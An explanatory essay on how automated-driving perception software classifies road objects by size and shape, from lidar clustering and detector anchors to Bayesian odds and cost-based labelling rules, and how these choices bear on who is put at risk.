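# Road-object classification by size and shape: how it affects human welfare in automated driving, and what this means for safety assurance

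## The claim, and the parts of a driving system it concerns

An automated vehicle is a car, van or lorry whose software does some or all of the driving. The software has to work out what is on and near the road. One step is object classification, in which a program assigns an object the sensors have detected to a category, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or traffic cone. Engineers call this category a label. Size and shape help the program choose the right label, since a lorry is long and tall, a cyclist is narrow and a cone tapers. Philosophers and risk researchers have taken an interest in classification because the vehicle's next move can depend on the label.

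In *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy (2019) claim that automated vehicles facing events that involve possible harm or loss of life "will make decisions which directly impact on human welfare", even if their makers have programmed them only to classify what they perceive "according to classifiers of size and shape". They add that such a vehicle will act on limited data and hold to values that relate to "object metrics of size, mass, and speed".

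The words "even if" matter because Cunneen and colleagues seem to have in mind about the crudest classifier that could still drive, one with no notion of age, innocence or what a person is. They argue that people's welfare depends on its output all the same. They are not describing the classifier in any particular car, and a camera picks up much more than an outline. Pointing out that modern vehicles use more than size and shape therefore doesn't refute their claim, since a refutation would have to show that the labels make no difference to anybody.

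### Where the claim comes from

The sentence is the second premise of an argument that Cunneen and colleagues call "the ethical challenge" and attribute to Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University. They contrast it with what they call the safety argument, which is roughly that automated vehicles will save lives because human error lies behind most crashes and software does not drink or get tired. For the claim about human error, they cite a US government analysis that assigns the critical reason for 94 per cent of crashes to the driver.

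Cunneen and colleagues are unconvinced by the safety argument as it stands. Removing bad human decisions is not enough, because the vehicle must also match the enormous number of good ones that people make on every uneventful trip. The vehicle will also bring new causes of crashes, among which they list sensor error and classification error. The ethical challenge is a separate objection, that even a vehicle that drives very well cannot recognise what is morally at stake in front of it.

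Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines an object that appears on the road directly ahead of a car in autonomous mode. Lin asks whether there is time to stop or hand control back to the person behind the wheel, whether the object is an animal, a person or something else, and whether the car should swerve and which way. The right response depends heavily on what the object is. Lin thinks running over a squirrel may be safer than swerving violently and losing control of the car, whereas hitting a deer or a cow is likely to do more damage than a spin would. Somebody therefore has to "assign costs or weights to various actions and objects", and Lin argues that people have to set these weights themselves because science and engineering can't reveal the right ones.

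Lin also shows how a physical quantity can stand in for a moral one. If a crash is unavoidable and the designers care only about the car's occupants, the car should hit whatever is lightest, which in Lin's example is an eight-year-old girl rather than an 80-year-old woman. If the designers care more about everyone outside the car, it should hit a heavier vehicle rather than a lighter one. In both cases the software compares masses, and the designers' priorities determine whether the car hits the lighter or the heavier option.

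However, the clause about size and shape appears to be Cunneen and colleagues' own wording. It is in neither Lin's chapter nor his 2013 article for *The Atlantic*, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. In the article's closest passage, Lin remarks that an obstacle's size affects what a driver should do, since you are less likely to survive hitting a cow than hitting a raccoon. That remark concerns the risk to the car's occupants, not how software recognises the animal.

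The two versions also differ over who decides. In Cunneen and colleagues' version, the vehicle does. Lin also talks about cars making decisions, but he puts most of the responsibility on programmers and manufacturers, who set the costs a year or more ahead and have plenty of time to think.

They only partly endorse the argument they have reconstructed. They agree with Lin that these vehicles are bound to face situations with a moral side, but they object to the framing, above all to the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They argue that this is an experiment on human moral psychology, and that Lin applies it to a machine that arrives at its outputs in a different way. They think its emotional pull has helped to produce headlines about "killer cars" and has drawn attention away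 from whether the comparison works at all. They would rather people asked how programmers set the machine to respond, and how it classified the objects and people around it.

In *Artificial Driving Intelligence and Moral Agency* (2019), Cunneen, Mullins and colleagues keep the trolley case, but use it to show how human and artificial driving differ before anyone applies moral theories. Their follow-up, *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* (2020), argues for dropping trolley framings and examining machine perception, classification and data privacy instead.

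### Three questions inside one sentence

The claim runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is whether the label a driving system gives an object affects who gets hurt. In principle, engineers can test this by keeping the scene fixed, changing the label, and checking whether the vehicle moves differently and whether anyone's chance of injury changes. After a crash, investigators can sometimes use the vehicle's stored data to work out whether a different label would have changed the outcome.

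Whether the system is therefore a decision-maker is a separate question that crash tests cannot settle. A speed hump changes who gets hurt on a street, but nobody thinks it makes decisions. A classifier differs because it gives different outputs for different inputs and the vehicle acts on them. Still, people can agree on every fact about how a classifier works and disagree about whether it makes decisions. Cunneen and colleagues use the word "decision" broadly. They write that an automated vehicle will typically make thousands of decisions affecting human welfare and life on every trip, which can only be true if routine outputs count as well as dilemmas.

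A separate question is whether a vehicle needs its own moral reasoning to be safe. Lin thinks that some driving decisions seem to require a sense of ethics. Cunneen and colleagues describe a general view in the industry that moral dilemmas on the road are too rare to justify the research and investment. Even if object classification affects injuries, it doesn't follow that the vehicle needs moral reasoning. A car that slows down for every object near the kerb that it can't confidently classify may well protect a child without representing the value of a child's life. The people who designed the car did whatever moral reasoning went into that behaviour.

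### From the sensors to the brakes

A car approaches an upright object, one metre tall, standing at the kerb. The object may be a child of three or four, or a household wheeled bin of about the same height. Height alone cannot distinguish them, and the outline doesn't help much from some angles, in poor light or when a parked car hides the lower half. The child may step into the road, whereas the bin will almost certainly stay where it is.

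The software's importance at that moment depends on who is driving. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the system controls steering, speed or both while a person supervises. At Levels 3, 4 and 5, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself but works only in set conditions, while a Level 5 system works wherever a person could drive.

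The claim applies most directly from Level 3 upwards, because no driver is supervising how the car brakes in response to an object's label. Level 4 driverless taxis already carry passengers in designated cities, although nobody had built a Level 5 system by late 2025. The claim can also apply to ordinary cars with a person at the wheel. The taxonomy leaves out automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly and does not drive on a sustained basis, but a braking system that has to recognise pedestrians still needs a classifier, and the label it assigns can affect the safety of a child at the kerb.

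The same document divides driving into subtasks, including detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing and carrying out a response, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed. This list does not prescribe a software design, but developers commonly build the software as a chain of stages that use the output of earlier stages. Tracking and prediction come between classification and planning.

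| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, radar echoes, reflected laser pulses | Camera images, distances, clouds of measured points |
| Detection | Sensor data | A box around each separate object, with its position and dimensions |
| Classification | The box and the sensor data inside it | A label, usually with a score for each possible category |
| Tracking | Boxes and labels from successive moments | One record per object, giving its past positions, speed and direction |
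| Prediction | The track, the label and often a map | One or more likely paths over the next few seconds |
| Planning | Predicted paths, the intended route, traffic rules | A path and speed for the vehicle |
| Control | The planned path and speed | Commands to the steering, motor and brakes |

The first four stages make up the perception system, which finds and describes what is around the vehicle. For the object at the kerb, detection gives a box about a metre high and perhaps half a metre wide. Up to this point, it makes no difference whether the object is a child or a bin. The classifier then turns the measurements into a category. For example, it might give "pedestrian" a score of 0.6 and "static object" a score of 0.4. Some designs pass both scores to the later stages, while others pass only the category "pedestrian", with no indication of how close the scores were.

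Tracking is less help than one might expect. A child who is waiting to cross and a bin that is waiting for collection produce the same track: position unchanged, speed zero. The label therefore has to do much of the work in prediction, where a stationary pedestrian gets some probability of stepping out and a static object gets roughly none. The planner, which is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from those predictions, and the controls carry out the plan. ("Chooses" is the normal engineering verb. Using it does not settle whether the system is a decision-maker.)

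A driving system obtains an object's size, mass and speed in different ways. Size comes from the detected box, and speed comes from the track or directly from radar. None of the vehicle's sensors measures mass, so software that uses it has to infer it, most obviously from the label. A wrong label can therefore distort an estimate of harm even when the size and speed measurements are accurate.

Real systems don't always separate these parts as the table does. One neural network often does detection and classification in a single pass. Some developers train a network to go from sensor data to a driving path, and such a network may produce explicit labels only as a side output, or not at all. The claim needs rewording for those vehicles, but it still applies, because a network that never produces the label "pedestrian" can still fail to respond differently to a child than to a bin.

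People make judgements at several points in this process. In a press interview that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excerpts under the title *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, Lin says some carmakers deny that ethics is a real problem while "making ethical judgment calls all the time". His examples are what objects the car will "see", how it will predict what they do next, and how it should react, which correspond fairly closely to perception, prediction and planning. Lin has worked with Ford, Tesla and other makers on such issues but cannot discuss the details, so this is an informed outsider's description, not a documented case.

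There is better evidence that failures occur at these stages. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, concludes in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that road testing exposes the limits of systems still in development, particularly in detecting hazards and predicting how road users will move. In the best-known case, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The Board adds that how dangerous these limits are depends on the redundancy and other safeguards the developer has put in place.

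## How size and shape become a label

The object at the kerb first appears in the software as a set of points. A lidar fires laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each echo takes to return, which is about a fifth of a microsecond for a wall 30 metres away. It also records each pulse's direction, so every echo becomes a point with three coordinates, usually with a number for how strongly the surface reflected the light. Engineers call the points from one sweep a point cloud.

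Lidar point clouds are large, but any one object gets only a small share of the points. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) reports about 180,000 points every tenth of a second for the lidar behind Waymo's public research data, and about 30,000 per sweep for the one behind nuScenes, another public dataset. Most of those points land on the road, buildings and parked cars. The harder of the two difficulty levels in Waymo's test includes objects with a single point on them, which is not enough to show their size or shape.

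### Points, clusters and boxes

The simplest way to turn points into objects doesn't use categories. *Perception component reference implementation design* describes this method for version 2.0.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software first removes the ground, which would otherwise connect everything standing on the road into one object. It then removes points that match a stored map of the street, such as those on walls and lamp posts. Finally, it groups the remaining points by distance. Two points belong to the same cluster if they are close together or if a chain of close neighbours links them.

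This rule makes predictable errors. It can put a child holding the handle of a bin in the same cluster as the bin, or split the bin into two clusters when a post stands in front of it. Autoware.Auto's *euclidean cluster nodes design*, from a related project, lists an option to ignore the vertical direction, which could merge a child under a low branch with the branch. In all these cases, the size is wrong before any classifier runs.

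The software then fits a shape around the cluster. A lidar detects only the surfaces that face it, so a car viewed from one corner appears as two lines of points in an L. *Efficient L-Shape Fitting for Vehicle Detection Using Laser Scanners* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) treats this step as an optimisation problem of finding the L that best fits the points. The software has to infer the two far sides of the resulting box, because no laser pulse has reached them.

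Autoware can choose a label from an object's fitted shape, but it can also start with the label. Its shape estimator takes a cluster that already has a label, often from a camera, and uses that label to decide how to fit a box, a cylinder or a convex hull (the tightest outline with no dents in it). If the fit fails in *label based euclidean cluster*, the version that labels individual points, Autoware uses a cylinder for a pedestrian and a box for everything else. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong size, as well as the reverse. The tracker uses the positions of plain lidar clusters but is set not to rely on their size or orientation.

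### Scoring the categories

*Classifying objects detected by 3D sensors for autonomous vehicle operation* (Delp, 2017), a patent assigned to Toyota, describes a classifier close to the one Cunneen and colleagues imagine. It draws a box around each cluster of points and measures the box's height, width, length and volume. It uses these and other measurements to calculate a probability for each category. Clusters with more points get more weight, and those with too few can get a weight of zero. The method ends with "driving the vehicle along a route based on the object's classification". The patent shows that engineers have linked box measurements to driving, though not that any Toyota on the road works this way. The classifier also uses the tracked object's velocity and acceleration, so even this fairly simple design goes beyond size and shape.

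Neural networks, programs whose numerical settings come from training on examples, have since taken over much of this work. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential one. It divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres on a side and treats all the points above a square as one pillar. Each point has nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, and its offsets from the average point and from the centre of the pillar. A small network condenses each pillar into 64 numbers. The result resembles an overhead photograph with 64 colour channels instead of three, and a second network scans it for objects as it would an ordinary picture.

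The detector uses size explicitly in its last step. It places a typical box for each category, called an anchor, at regular positions across the scene in two orientations, then outputs a score and a set of corrections for each placed box. Yan, Mao and Li (2018), in *SECOND*, set their anchors to the average sizes in the training part of KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, reasoning that the objects "are of approximately fixed sizes".

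| Category | Width (m) | Length (m) | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.6 | 3.9 | 1.56 (1.5 in PointPillars) |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.73 |
| Cyclist | 0.6 | 1.76 | 1.73 |

Lang and colleagues say they took their anchors from *VoxelNet* (2017), an earlier detector that uses the same figures. The dimensions for a typical pedestrian are evidently those of an adult.

The corrections to width, length and height are logarithms of a ratio. If the true height is $h$ and the typical height is $h_a$, the network should output

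$$\Delta h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}.$$

For an object one metre tall and the pedestrian box, the log of the height ratio is log(1/1.73), or about −0.55. The network can produce this value, so the detector can describe a child of that height, but the output has to be far from the value for a typical adult.

During training, the software also uses the typical boxes to decide which locations count as examples of a pedestrian. It compares each typical box with a real object's box, both seen from above, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For pedestrians, a ratio above 0.5 counts as a match and one below 0.35 as background, and the software ignores anything in between. A typical box also counts as a match if no other overlaps the real object more.

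Suppose the child's true footprint is 0.4 by 0.4 metres, or 0.16 square metres. The pedestrian box covers 0.48 square metres, so the best possible overlap ratio is 0.33, and the child is matched to the box only through the best-overlap rule. A common 240-litre wheeled bin has a footprint of roughly 0.58 by 0.74 metres and a ratio of about 0.89, so it fits the typical pedestrian's footprint much better than the child does.

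The network won't necessarily label the bin a pedestrian, because the typical box is only a starting point. The score comes from patterns in the points, which the network learned partly from street furniture that nobody had marked as a person. Lidar-only detectors do make this kind of mistake, though. Lang and colleagues report that theirs easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, and often mixed up pedestrians and cyclists. It once labelled a pedestrian and a table together as a cyclist. On KITTI's moderate cases, it scored 75 out of 100 for cars, 59 for cyclists and 44 for pedestrians, using a measure that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms.

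Height estimates may also be unreliable. *Optimisation of the PointPillars network for 3D object detection in point clouds* (2020) compares PointPillars with stronger methods on cars. PointPillars trailed them by about 7 per cent when boxes were judged from above and by about 10 per cent when they were judged in three dimensions, which the paper takes as a sign that the network doesn't estimate height very well. The gap may be different for children or bins, but a measured height of "one metre" may still be off by a fair amount.

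Detectors no longer need typical boxes. Yin and colleagues dropped them in CenterPoint, the detector Autoware now uses by default. Their network produces one overhead map for each category, and a peak in the pedestrian map marks the probable centre of a pedestrian. The detector then takes its estimates of size, orientation and velocity from that spot. Dropping the boxes improved their detection score by three to four points with the rest of the network unchanged. The network still uses separate categories, but size became more of an output, estimated alongside the label.

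The scores need careful reading. In the two-stage version of CenterPoint, the final score for an object is

$$Q = \sqrt{Y \times I},$$

where $Y$ is the height of the peak in the category's map and $I$ is the network's estimate of how well its box fits the object. With $Y$ at 0.6 and $I$ at 0.4, the score is 0.49. It would be a mistake to read that as a 49 per cent chance that the object is a pedestrian, because a clearly recognised person in a badly placed box also scores low. Autoware applies a threshold of 0.35 to the scores of its main CenterPoint model. An object that falls below it drops out of that detector's results, and the car then has to rely on its other detectors to report it.

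### What cameras and radar add

Cameras pick up details that lidar mostly misses, such as a face, a school bag or a council logo on a bin lid. They are also better at detecting some objects that are far away or behind trees. In one of Autoware's setups, a neural network draws labelled 2D boxes on the camera image. The software then projects each lidar cluster onto that image and gives it the label of the box it falls into. Lidar still provides the object's position and outline, but the label comes from the object's appearance, so the size of the cluster may have very little to do with it.

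An object's size is hard to judge with a single camera, because a nearby toy car and a distant real one can fill the same area of the image. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Car Detection in Images using Context and Scale*, Held, Levinson and Thrun (2012) use a calibrated camera and the vehicle's position on a road map to estimate roughly how large a car should look at each place in the image. Checking for the right scale made their detector 3.3 times as fast as the baseline, and using scale and context together made it considerably more accurate.

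Radar times echoes as lidar does, but it uses radio waves and produces a much coarser picture. *CenterFusion* (2020) therefore first estimates an object's depth, dimensions and orientation from the camera image, then searches the region around that estimate for matching radar detections. Radar gives little information about height, so the method stretches each detection into a vertical pillar before looking for a match.

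Radar is useful for measuring speed because waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency, and this Doppler shift gives the speed at once. For a radar at 77 gigahertz, a common frequency in cars, a person walking straight towards a stationary vehicle at 1.4 metres per second shifts the echo by about 720 hertz. However, the shift depends only on movement along the line between the radar and the object, so a child walking straight across the road in front of the car produces almost no shift.

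The other way to get speed is to divide the change in position along the track by the time between measurements. This works in every direction, but it requires at least two sightings and magnifies small errors in position. If each position is off by 5 centimetres at random and the sightings are a tenth of a second apart, the typical error in speed is about 0.7 metres per second, or half walking pace. Longer tracks reduce the error but take more time to build.

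The Tempe crash shows this difference. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and estimated her speed on that first detection. Lidar first detected an object 0.4 seconds later but could not give its speed, because the system had no earlier lidar position to compare.

| Quantity | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Distance | Measured by lidar and radar; inferred from the image if there are only cameras |
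| Size of the visible side | Measured by lidar, if enough points land on it |
| Full size | Inferred from the visible side, and often from the category |
| Speed towards or away from the car | Measured by radar |
| Speed across the car's path | Inferred from the track |
| Category | Inferred from all of the above, plus appearance and place |
| Mass | Guessed from the category or the size |

Of the size, mass and speed listed by Cunneen and colleagues, mass is the least certain, because the car has to guess it but can at least partly measure the other two. Volume is a poor guide to mass. An empty 240-litre bin weighs roughly as much as a three-year-old but takes up far more space, and a full one can weigh several times more while looking the same.

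### One metre tall

How much does a height of one metre tell the car about the object at the kerb? Suppose the lidar has measured it correctly, the object is definitely either a child or a bin, and bins are 19 times as common at that spot. Before any measurement, the probability of a child is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the probability after the height $h$ comes in:

$$P(\text{child}\mid h)=\frac{P(h\mid \text{child})\,P(\text{child})}{P(h\mid \text{child})\,P(\text{child})+P(h\mid \text{bin})\,P(\text{bin})}$$

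$P(h\mid\text{child})$ is the chance that a child at that spot would give this height, and $P(h\mid\text{bin})$ is the same for a bin. If both are 0.3, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the denominator is 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.3, so the probability that the object is a child stays at 5 per cent. The result is the same for any nonzero value, as long as both chances are equal. The height measurement was accurate, but it didn't help the car distinguish a child from a bin.

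Size helps tell objects apart only when their categories differ in size. A height of 1.75 metres would almost rule out a bin, and size is enough to tell a lorry from a cyclist without a camera. But small children are about as tall as much street furniture, so height can't reliably tell them apart.

Other evidence can change the 5 per cent probability that the object is a child, which is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its likelihood with a child to its likelihood with a bin. If a camera classifier reports a person, and does so 100 times as often for real children as for bins, the odds become 100 to 19 and the probability rises to 84 per cent. To raise the probability from 5 to 95 per cent, the evidence would have to be 361 times as likely with a child as with a bin.

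Stillness also counts as evidence that the object is a bin. Suppose a child at the kerb stands still for a full second half the time, while a bin always does. After one motionless second, the odds that the object is a child fall to 1 to 38, a probability of 2.6 per cent. The calculation is correct, but if the object is a child, the car assigns a higher probability to a bin just before the child steps out.

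The odds that an object at the kerb is a child rather than a bin, before its size and shape are measured, depend on place and time. There may be more children than bins outside a school at home time, but a hundred bins for every child in a residential street on collection day. Software could use a map and a clock to take account of this.

Multiplying the odds only works if each piece of evidence is independent of the rest. If a bin has a poster of a child's face stuck to it, ten camera frames of the bin will all produce the same mistake, and treating them as independent sightings would push the calculated probability of a child close to 1. A neural network normally learns how common things are from its training data instead of carrying out this calculation step by step, so a network trained on streets where bins stay indoors may start from the wrong odds on a street where they are left out.

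Even if the 5 per cent figure is correct, what the car should do also depends on how bad it is to brake for a bin compared with failing to brake for a child. The designers have to make that comparison.

### How much of "only size and shape" is left

Current systems use more than size and shape to classify objects. Even PointPillars, which has no camera, takes reflectance as an input, so a retroreflective vest could in principle affect the result. Systems with cameras also use colour and texture, and tracking adds movement. Classification by size and shape alone is still a useful worst case to reason from, because lidar-only detectors come fairly close to it and do confuse people and poles.

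A more serious challenge to the claim is that a car may not need to classify an object to avoid hitting it. Besides labelled objects, Autoware sends its planner the points from every obstacle the vehicle must avoid, such as construction cones. Autoware describes this information as "more primitive than detected objects". If the classifier fails to report the child but lidar points still land on her, the planner still has an obstacle at her position to steer around.

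The planner also receives an occupancy grid, a map of the ground divided into cells, which Autoware uses to mark blind spots that someone could emerge from. A child hidden behind the bin has no points, box or label, but the grid can still show that the space there is out of sight.

Other designs extend the idea to three dimensions. They divide the space around the car into small cubes, and a network estimates which ones are full. This protects the car against objects missing from its list of categories, such as an overturned trailer or a mattress. It is less useful for telling a child at the kerb from a bin of similar size and shape, because both fill much the same cubes. Some versions also estimate how the contents of each cube are moving, but the estimate for a child who is standing still is zero. The car can avoid the spot where the child is standing, but it still needs some way to recognise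 that she might step into the road.

End-to-end networks do without the list in a different way. Since at least the mid-2010s, engineers have trained networks to turn camera images directly into steering by imitating recorded human driving. Nobody has to label the pedestrians in those images. If the human drivers slowed down near children but not near bins, the network may learn to do the same, which requires it to detect some difference between them. That distinction is encoded in millions of numerical settings, so an engineer can't simply look up whether the car took an object for a child. Engineers can still test whether the car would have behaved differently with a bin in the same place.

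Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can describe an object in words that engineers did not list in advance. A description such as "toddler letting go of an adult's hand" is far more useful for predicting what happens next than "pedestrian". Each vehicle has to be tested to check whether the descriptions are reliable and arrive in time to affect the braking.

Commercial developers mix these approaches. Tesla has publicly shown camera-based occupancy networks, and Wayve has built its system around end-to-end learning. Nvidia has released driving models that produce written reasoning along with a path. Waymo's researchers have experimented with a model based on Google's Gemini that can output labelled objects as well as a route, and the company's public research data still marks vehicles and pedestrians as separate categories. These companies disclose much less about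 the software in their customers' cars than Autoware does about its own, so outsiders can't easily tell how much that software still relies on explicit categories. The screens in Teslas and Waymo taxis show people, cars and cones as different figures, so some part of the software still sorts them, although this doesn't prove that the planner uses the same labels.

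## How the list of categories and the cost of errors are chosen

A classifier can only give an object a label from a list that its developers wrote in advance. The developers also choose the rule that turns a set of probabilities into one label. Both choices depend on somebody's view of which differences between objects and which mistakes matter, even if the developers only copied a default.

### What goes on the list

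Research classifiers usually take their categories from their training dataset. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) compares the main driving datasets and finds at most 23 categories for detecting separate objects, and between 24 and 66 for labelling every pixel of an image. The datasets define their categories inconsistently and with no clear connection to traffic law or safety.

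The 23 nuScenes categories separate children from adults and include one for things people push or pull, such as wheeled bins. But the standard nuScenes detection test merges children and adults into "pedestrian" and leaves out bins, wheelchairs and pushchairs. A detector built for that test therefore can't label a bin or report that a pedestrian is a child.

Mori and colleagues base their categories on what a car must do about each kind of object. They go through Germany's road traffic regulations and list every duty that applies to an ordinary car. At a pedestrian crossing, for instance, the driver must let pedestrians cross, so the software has to recognise both the crossing and the pedestrians. Objects that call for exactly the same behaviour go into one category, so trees and walls can share a category. The categories form a hierarchy, with more duties further down each branch. If a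 category could go under several branches, they use the penalties in Germany's catalogue of traffic fines to choose one, so the structure reflects some of the legislators' priorities.

The next step adds categories where collisions differ in severity or likelihood. It separates vulnerable road users from people in vehicles, and obstacles that would probably injure somebody from those that wouldn't. It also distinguishes anything that moves erratically. Mori and colleagues give animals and children as examples. The last step adds everyday names from the law and the datasets, because people have to label the training images and networks have to learn from appearance.

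The resulting list has 49 legal and safety categories and 100 perceptual ones, although the counts Mori and colleagues give for the separate steps add up to only 45 and 80. By either count, the list is much longer than those in the datasets, but it leaves out the different kinds of traffic sign. It is based on argument and one country's law, and nobody has shown that a car using it would drive more safely.

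Some objects will not be on any list. Many classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the labels they have, so they must label a mattress in the road as a car, a pedestrian or whatever else it most resembles. Detectors that score each category separately may report nothing, and the car then depends on the unlabelled obstacle points described earlier. A category based on duties works better for these objects, because a car must avoid a dangerous obstacle whether or not that type of object is listed.

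An unsure classifier can fall back on a more cautious category when a general category has only one stricter category beneath it, because the car can then assume the stricter one and follow its extra rules. Mori and colleagues find four such cases but reject two of them, since wrongly assuming a motorway or a built-up area would make the car drive at a badly wrong speed. For most other pairs of categories, a wrong label makes the car break a traffic rule. Mori and colleagues call these errors critical, though they don't necessarily cause injury.

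The direction of an error matters too. Labelling a child as a dog may be worse than labelling a dog as a child. A list of categories cannot show which error is worse, so the rule that picks the label has to take this into account.

### Three ways to pick a label

In the earlier example, the object one metre tall has a 5 per cent probability of being a child and a 95 per cent probability of being a bin. Here $x$ is the sensor data and $k$ is the true category.

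The usual rule picks the most probable label:

$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_k P(k\mid x)$$

Here the label is "bin", and it would stay "bin" until the probability of a child passed 50 per cent.

Another rule picks the label under which the data are most likely, and takes no account of how common each category is:

$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_k P(x\mid k)=\arg\max_k \frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(k)}$$

In the example, a child and a bin were equally likely to give a height of one metre, so this rule produces a tie. If the data were twice as likely with a child as with a bin, the rule would label the object "child", even though the probability of a child would be only 9.5 per cent.

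The third rule picks the label with the lowest expected cost. Developers first fill in a cost matrix, a table that says how bad it is to assign each label when each category is the true one. Suppose missing a child is 20 times as bad as a false alarm:

| | Really a child | Really a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "child" | 0 | 1 |
| Labelled "bin" | 20 | 0 |

If $c(j,k)$ is the cost of label $j$ when the truth is $k$, the rule is

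$$\hat{k}=\arg\min_j \sum_k c(j,k)\,P(k\mid x).$$

Suppose an object has a 95% chance of being a bin and a 5% chance of being a child. Mistaking a child for a bin has a cost of 20, and mistaking a bin for a child has a cost of 1. The expected cost of classifying the object as a bin is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the expected cost of classifying it as a child is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The car therefore treats the object as a child, even though it is much more likely to be a bin.

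With two categories, the rule comes down to a threshold. If missing a child costs $R$ times as much as a false alarm, the label should be "child" whenever

$$P(\text{child}\mid x) > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

If mistaking a child for a bin is counted as 20 times as bad as the reverse, the threshold for treating an object as a child is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, and an object with a 5 per cent probability of being a child is just above it. If the ratio is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent, and the same object is labelled a bin, although the sensors and the network work exactly as before. Even at a ratio of 20, the label changes to bin if the child stands still for a second, which lowered the probability to 2.6 per cent in the earlier calculation. The ratio would then have to be above 38 for the car to keep treating her as a child.

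This calculation assumes that the network's 5 per cent estimate is accurate. If only 3 in 100 of the objects it scores at 5 per cent are children, the true probability is below the threshold of 4.8 per cent, and "bin" would have been the better label. Developers therefore have to check how well the scores match real frequencies before they use a cost ratio to choose labels.

### The costs hidden in a default

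Developers who pick the most probable label implicitly assign the same cost to every error, as Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) show in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*. If every error costs $\lambda$, the expected cost of label $k$ is $\lambda(1-P(k\mid x))$, which is lowest for the most probable label. Chan and colleagues call this valuation "robotistic", since it treats missing a child as no worse than slowing down for a bin.

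The rule that ignores how common things are in effect weights each error in inverse proportion to the frequency of the missed category. Where there are 19 bins for every child, it treats missing a child as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems an improvement. But outside a school where children outnumber bins three to one, it treats missing a child as only a third as bad as a false alarm. It would then label an object "bin" even if the object had a 70 per cent chance of being a child. Rarity is therefore a poor measure of how much an error matters, although it may work well enough on roads where people are always rare.

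A fixed threshold also implies how bad a missed object is relative to a false alarm. Autoware's detection scores aren't probabilities, so nobody can work out this ratio from its cut-off of 0.35. If they were, the cut-off would mean that a missed object was about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

The list of categories can also change the outcome. Suppose a network assigns an object probabilities of 0.3 for child, 0.25 for adult and 0.45 for bin. The most probable label is "bin", although the combined probability that the object is a person is 0.55. If the developers had put children and adults into one category, the label would have been "person". A cost matrix can correct this by assigning a low cost to confusing a child with an adult. Chan and colleagues do something similar in their experiments, setting a cost of only 0.1 for mistakes within a group of related categories.

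Passing all the probabilities to the planner only postpones the choice, because the planner then has to weigh a small chance that the object is a child against the drawbacks of slowing down.

### What different costs do to the same network

The experiments so far suggest that, at least with cameras, networks are uncertain enough for the choice among the three rules to affect which people they detect.

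Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this on images owned by the Volkswagen Group. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image. In their training set of 19,800 images, which included motorways and country roads, pixels showing drivable surface outnumbered those showing people by more than a hundred to one. Training on such data biases a network towards predicting road. Without changing the trained network, they replaced the rule that picks the most probable label with the one that corrects for frequency, and applied it to 200 test images. They estimated frequencies separately for each position in the image, because people hardly ever appeared near the top.

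Recall is the share of what is really a person that the software labels as one, so low recall means missed detections. Precision is the share of what it labels as a person that really is one, so low precision means false alarms. With the corrected rule, average recall for people rose from 48.1 to 73.1 per cent, while precision fell from 61.1 to 37.4 per cent. The images contained 368 separate regions showing people. The usual rule labelled 289 regions as people and the corrected rule labelled 857, so many of the extra ones were false.

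In their paper on the ethical dilemma, Chan and colleagues change the costs directly. Using Cityscapes, a public set of city street images, they compare equal costs with two invented cost matrices. The "altruistic" matrix gives priority to everyone on the road, especially pedestrians. It makes mistaking a person for road 1,000 times as bad as the reverse, so in a choice between those two labels, the system would choose "person" whenever the probability of a person was above about 0.1 per cent. The "egoistic" matrix is based only on the passenger's interests, so overlooking a building is worse than overlooking a pedestrian.

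| Costs | Recall for people, road ahead | Precision, road ahead | Recall for people, pavement | Precision, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% | 39.4% |
| Equal | 95.0% | 89.9% | 93.9% | 88.4% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% | 54.8% | 95.1% |

All three rows come from the same network and images. On the pavement, where the child is standing, the network misses almost half of the pixels that belong to people when it uses the egoistic costs, and almost none when it uses the altruistic costs. But with the altruistic costs, about six in ten of the pixels it labels as a person show something else.

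These are percentages of pixels, not of people. The network mostly had trouble with people who were partly hidden, such as those behind cars or around corners, and missing a few pixels at the edge of a pedestrian may not matter. Chan and colleagues also say they made up the matrices for the study, and a real developer would be unlikely to choose either. Networks have improved since 2019, so the same change in costs would probably affect fewer pixels today, but it would still affect some because no network classifies every pixel with certainty.

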